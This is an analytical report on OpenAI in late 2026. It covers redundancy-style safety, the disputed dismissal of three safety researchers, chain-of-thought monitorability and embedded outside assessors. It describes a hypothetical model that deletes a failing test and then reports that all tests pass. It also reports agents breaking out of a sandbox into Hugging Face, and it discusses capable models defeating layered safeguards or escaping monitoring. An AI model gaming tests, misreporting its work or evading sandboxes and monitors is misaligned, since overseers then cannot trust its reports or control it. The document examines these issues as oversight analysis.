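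A defender of OpenAI would say the pauses show the method working as intended. Robinson could answer that they followed a summer of break-ins, and that a company with proper stopping rules would have halted sooner. Deciding when a pause should end is hard for everyone. Toner said there is no "settled science" of developing AI safely and that all the companies are improvising. Without an agreed standard, OpenAI has to decide for itself when it has fixed enough to resume, while its competitors continue.

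In a September blog post about recursive self-improvement, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". That month he also acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

Self-improving AI is a particular problem for a company that learns from failures, because it shortens the time between models. The company has to notice a fault, find its cause, and build and test a fix. If that takes two months and a new generation takes a year, the company can fix most faults before they reach a more capable model. If AI cuts that year to one month, the company will have trained two more models before the first fix is ready.

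A pause gives developers time to fix problems, so Pachocki's caution is compatible with iterative deployment, but only if development moves only as fast as problems can be fixed. Robinson described the opposite, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and telling Klein that work there was frenetic and staff were close to exhaustion. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the pace it was moving.

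Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a different answer when he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. He said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that companies already faced civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Liability does give a company a reason to secure its sandbox, but courts act after the damage, so it has the same weakness as trial and error when the damage can't be undone. Huang also has a financial interest in opposing a slowdown, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that would sit idle.

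### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

Robinson wanted AI companies to work like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The passengers are still safe because the airline has another safeguard to catch the error.

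This suits the incidents of 2026 well. When the automatic shut-off failed, an independent backup could have ended the training run. One example is a timer that cuts the power unless a person confirms every ten minutes that all is well. A company would also be less likely to switch off its safeguards by accident if two people had to approve any change to them.

Backups are less reliable against something that is trying to get past them than against accidental failures in a machine such as a reactor. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, as when a mechanic's tiredness has no effect on the inspector, all three will fail together only once in a thousand times. But a capable model could look for a weakness that all three share. If the trick that beats the first usually beats the others, the true figure may be closer to one in ten.

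Robinson raised this problem on NPR, asking what would happen if a model became better at getting out of the sandbox than people were at keeping it in. People would then have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing, he said. This is why he asked for new science, which nuclear engineers can't supply, as well as borrowed expertise.

The history of these industries also complicates Robinson's argument. Tom's Hardware pointed out that they learned about redundancy from disasters that killed thousands of people. Aviation became safe partly by trial and error, and OpenAI says roughly the same about AI. But AI companies can adopt the lessons without repeating the disasters. Many of those lessons are about people who are hurried, tired or too sure of themselves, and Robinson says OpenAI has plenty of such people.

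Aviation also shows that a company can be required to meet a standard first and still learn from use. A new type of airliner must pass certification tests before it carries passengers, although nobody expects the tests to find every fault, and investigators keep learning from accidents for as long as the type flies. Under such a system, OpenAI could keep learning from deployment, but it could no longer decide by itself what counts as good enough. Robinson told NPR that governments could help by making this kind of redundancy an expectation.

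OpenAI could follow the least expensive part of Robinson's advice without government involvement. According to Wallstreetcn, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without a crash. OpenAI could prove him wrong by naming one. If it can't, it could hire a few such people for far less than it would cost to shelve another model.

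## October 2026: OpenAI explains the dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026, days before David Robinson's essay appeared. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said it was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outsiders. OpenAI's research leaders then said they agreed with the researchers' main recommendations, so the dispute is mostly about why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

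### What the three worked on

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak was on OpenAI's safety team, while Wang and Balesni worked on alignment. OpenAI let METR investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. The researchers say Wang coined the term "pacing", which July's open letter used to call for a slowdown.

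### What a model's scratchpad can reveal

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, or scratchpad, and reading it is one of the main ways to monitor a model.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix software so that it passes ten tests. The model gets nine to pass but not the tenth, and writes on its scratchpad that it will delete that test. It then reports that all the tests pass, which is true of the nine that remain. A monitor that reads the scratchpad can catch the deletion immediately. If the developer replaces the model with one that does more of its thinking without writing it down, the monitor may see only the report. A person could still find the missing test by checking the files, but that is slow when hundreds of agents are producing files all day.

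OpenAI's researchers used scratchpads in this way to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this view of a model's reasoning. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the readable scratchpad a "happy coincidence". Developers got this visibility while trying to get better answers, so they could lose it while trying to improve something else.

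By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a copy without the company's secrets.

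On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". But that month he acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and said publicly that he worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI has not said how much of Astra's misbehaviour its monitors would now miss. Still, his admission means Korbak and Balesni were right that OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor.

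### Phones, Signal and an executive's inbox

Within weeks of the article, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had messaged Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set those chats to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

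| | What each says OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake |

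None of them, they say, received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because the IT department's records would show whether she asked it to remove her access. She says she made the request nearly a year earlier, that the department did not remove the access, and that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She also says she told the executive about the mistake immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

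The Signal chats are harder to judge. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they do protect secrets if somebody steals a phone. But once the messages were deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers could use them to rule out a leak. Korbak had been talking to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack, so he had an approved channel. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

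Balesni opposed designs that hide a model's reasoning and had discussed them with an outsider who agreed with him, and a reporter then learned about one of the designs. These facts gave OpenAI understandable reasons to suspect him, but they could also have given it a pretext to dismiss an inconvenient critic. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who was a METR contractor on the Hugging Face investigation and has since joined METR's staff, denies giving confidential information to The Information, as do the three researchers. OpenAI's public statements accuse the researchers of mishandling information but not of being the site's source.

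### The letter of 8 October

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they recommended that OpenAI keep its public promise to embed outside auditors and not use the dismissals as a "pretext" for ending those partnerships. They also recommended that it preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere.

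They also defended their conduct, writing that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies while the work went on. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He had acted "within the company's norms as they stood at the time", they wrote in the letter, as quoted by Financial Express.

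OpenAI says the three researchers violated "clear policies", while the researchers say they followed the norms. Both could be true. A company might ban personal messaging apps in its handbook while half its staff, including managers, use them every day. If it then dismissed three people for using one, it would be enforcing a real rule, but their colleagues would reasonably ask why it had picked those three. OpenAI could answer that question by saying how many of the other people it questioned had used Signal and what happened to them, but it has not done so.

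### What the research leaders replied

OpenAI published its research leaders' reply the next day, and The Indian Express (2026) reproduced it in full.

OpenAI's leaders began by saying that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. If so, the researchers left the most serious part out of their letter. But OpenAI has published neither the findings nor a description of the breach. The leaders said they generally keep employment matters private. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a personnel file, but a poor reason to withhold it from the people it concerns. Balesni publicly invited the company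 to write to the researchers with any specific concerns. OpenAI may have been worried about a lawsuit, or about describing secrets to people it no longer trusted.

The leaders then denied retaliation, writing, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." In their favour, Balesni kept his job for weeks after presenting the chief scientist with a proposal to restrict model designs, and OpenAI dismissed him only after it had a leak to investigate. The leaders also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. That is hard to reconcile with Wang's account of a misdirected tap on her phone, which she reported herself, unless her account leaves something out.

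Balesni's account resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his 2024 dismissal for leaking, but two cases are not enough to prove that OpenAI uses leaks as an excuse for firing people.

The leaders said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. OpenAI announced the details in November.

Finally, they agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". They cited the company's research publication *Monitoring Monitorability*, and the tests it had since released for others to use, as evidence of its work on the problem. Such tests are useful because a developer must be able to measure monitorability to notice when it is losing it. They also pointed to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki's writing and posts on OpenAI's alignment blog.

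But Balesni had asked for a limit on what companies build, and research does not provide one. OpenAI had a research programme on monitorability and still made Astra harder to monitor. The leaders named no design that the company would give up, even if its competitors gave it up too. They have a reasonable argument for acting together, since a developer that rejects a more capable design alone may fall behind. Pachocki's worry about a race is a version of this argument, which would be more convincing if OpenAI said what it would agree to. "Let's see how that pans out," Wang wrote after the company said it strongly agreed with the letter.

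### Which claims anyone can check

| Question | OpenAI | The three researchers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are outside assessors valuable? | Yes | Yes | No dispute; the assessors' terms show how much access they get |
| Should developers preserve monitorability? | Yes | Yes | No dispute; tests on successive models show whether they are doing so |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They mishandled information | They raised concerns or worked with outsiders | The unpublished investigation, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same |
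| Did OpenAI authorise the contacts with METR? | It had not approved Signal | Korbak's job was to talk to METR | The written policies and the messages, some of which no longer exist |
| Are colleagues afraid to speak? | Critical debate happens every day | Former colleagues say they are afraid | An anonymous survey by an outsider |

OpenAI had named Korbak to the team working with METR, so he had permission to talk to its investigators. The remaining dispute is over which channel he used and what he told them.

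The evidence that employees are afraid is second-hand. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties", and he has an obvious interest in people believing it. But frightened employees seldom give interviews, so the shortage of named witnesses is only weak evidence against his claim. OpenAI's research leaders are in a poor position to contradict him, because employees who fear their managers are unlikely to tell them. The Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, could read the investigation and commission a survey, but it does not appear to have published a view on either.

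### From "employee-like access" to four contracts

Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent assessors "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

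Anthropic announced its own agreement in October, under which METR's staff would get hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Employees could share information with them, except in categories such as "model architectures" that Anthropic considered too likely to leak. This exception covers the subject that Korbak and Balesni had been raising at OpenAI. METR might be able to tell that an Anthropic model had become harder to monitor, but not which design choice was responsible.

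On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The researchers' most specific fear, that the company would use their dismissal to drop METR, had therefore not come true.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may interview |
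| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and test its monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

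Transluce, a nonprofit assessor, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce had just signed a contract with OpenAI and had little reason to understate that access. OpenAI had therefore not fulfilled Altman's promise by December 2026.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the arrangements on X, writing that the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted her and a company spokesperson, who said that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Her claim is compatible with Transluce's, because assessors can have deep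 access to only a few things. For example, Transluce is due to see the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. Transluce also expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Korbak was less patient, calling Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. In the accord, OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it can allow those without treating anyone like an employee.

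The assessors won some useful rights. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the cuts affected its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Under these terms, OpenAI can withhold evidence from the public, but it will be difficult for the company to hide that it has done so.

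The restriction on internal models is a bigger problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI, and many of the departing staff worry most about systems the company has not yet released. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, the committee will learn of it but the public will not.

OpenAI also partly decides who assesses it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company often approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which of its own staff they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm the point about approving team members. OpenAI can reasonably screen visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest, but an assessor would be more independent if somebody else, such as the Safety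 and Security Committee, did the screening.

Even generous access would be of limited use without enough time. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days on site and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people for four months, a large improvement. Its work will run into 2027, and Transluce was due to start only in early December, so neither could yet say much about OpenAI's safeguards.

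### Whether staff can talk to the assessors

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. An assessor with Slack access would see staff disagreeing about a risk before anyone wrote an official account of it.

Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what any employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

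An engineer who is not on the list might think that OpenAI's monitoring missed something serious. She would know more clearly than Korbak did whom she may talk to, and Korbak himself has called for clear rules on contact with auditors. But she could not tell Apollo about the problem without OpenAI learning that she tried, and she would have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over talking to outsiders. OpenAI could let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence, with the assessor bound to protect the company's secrets. That would keep the information from competitors and give employees like her much less to fear.

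### Congress and California

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said of the first reports of the dismissals, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." He promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. By 31 October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Such requests from members of Congress put pressure on OpenAI but do not oblige it to open its files.

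California sued OpenAI in mid-November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. As ITPro describes it, the suit is about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, not the three researchers, and no court appears to have examined their dismissal. But if California has to prove its claim about the company's culture, its lawyers may well ask for the investigation that OpenAI has declined to publish.
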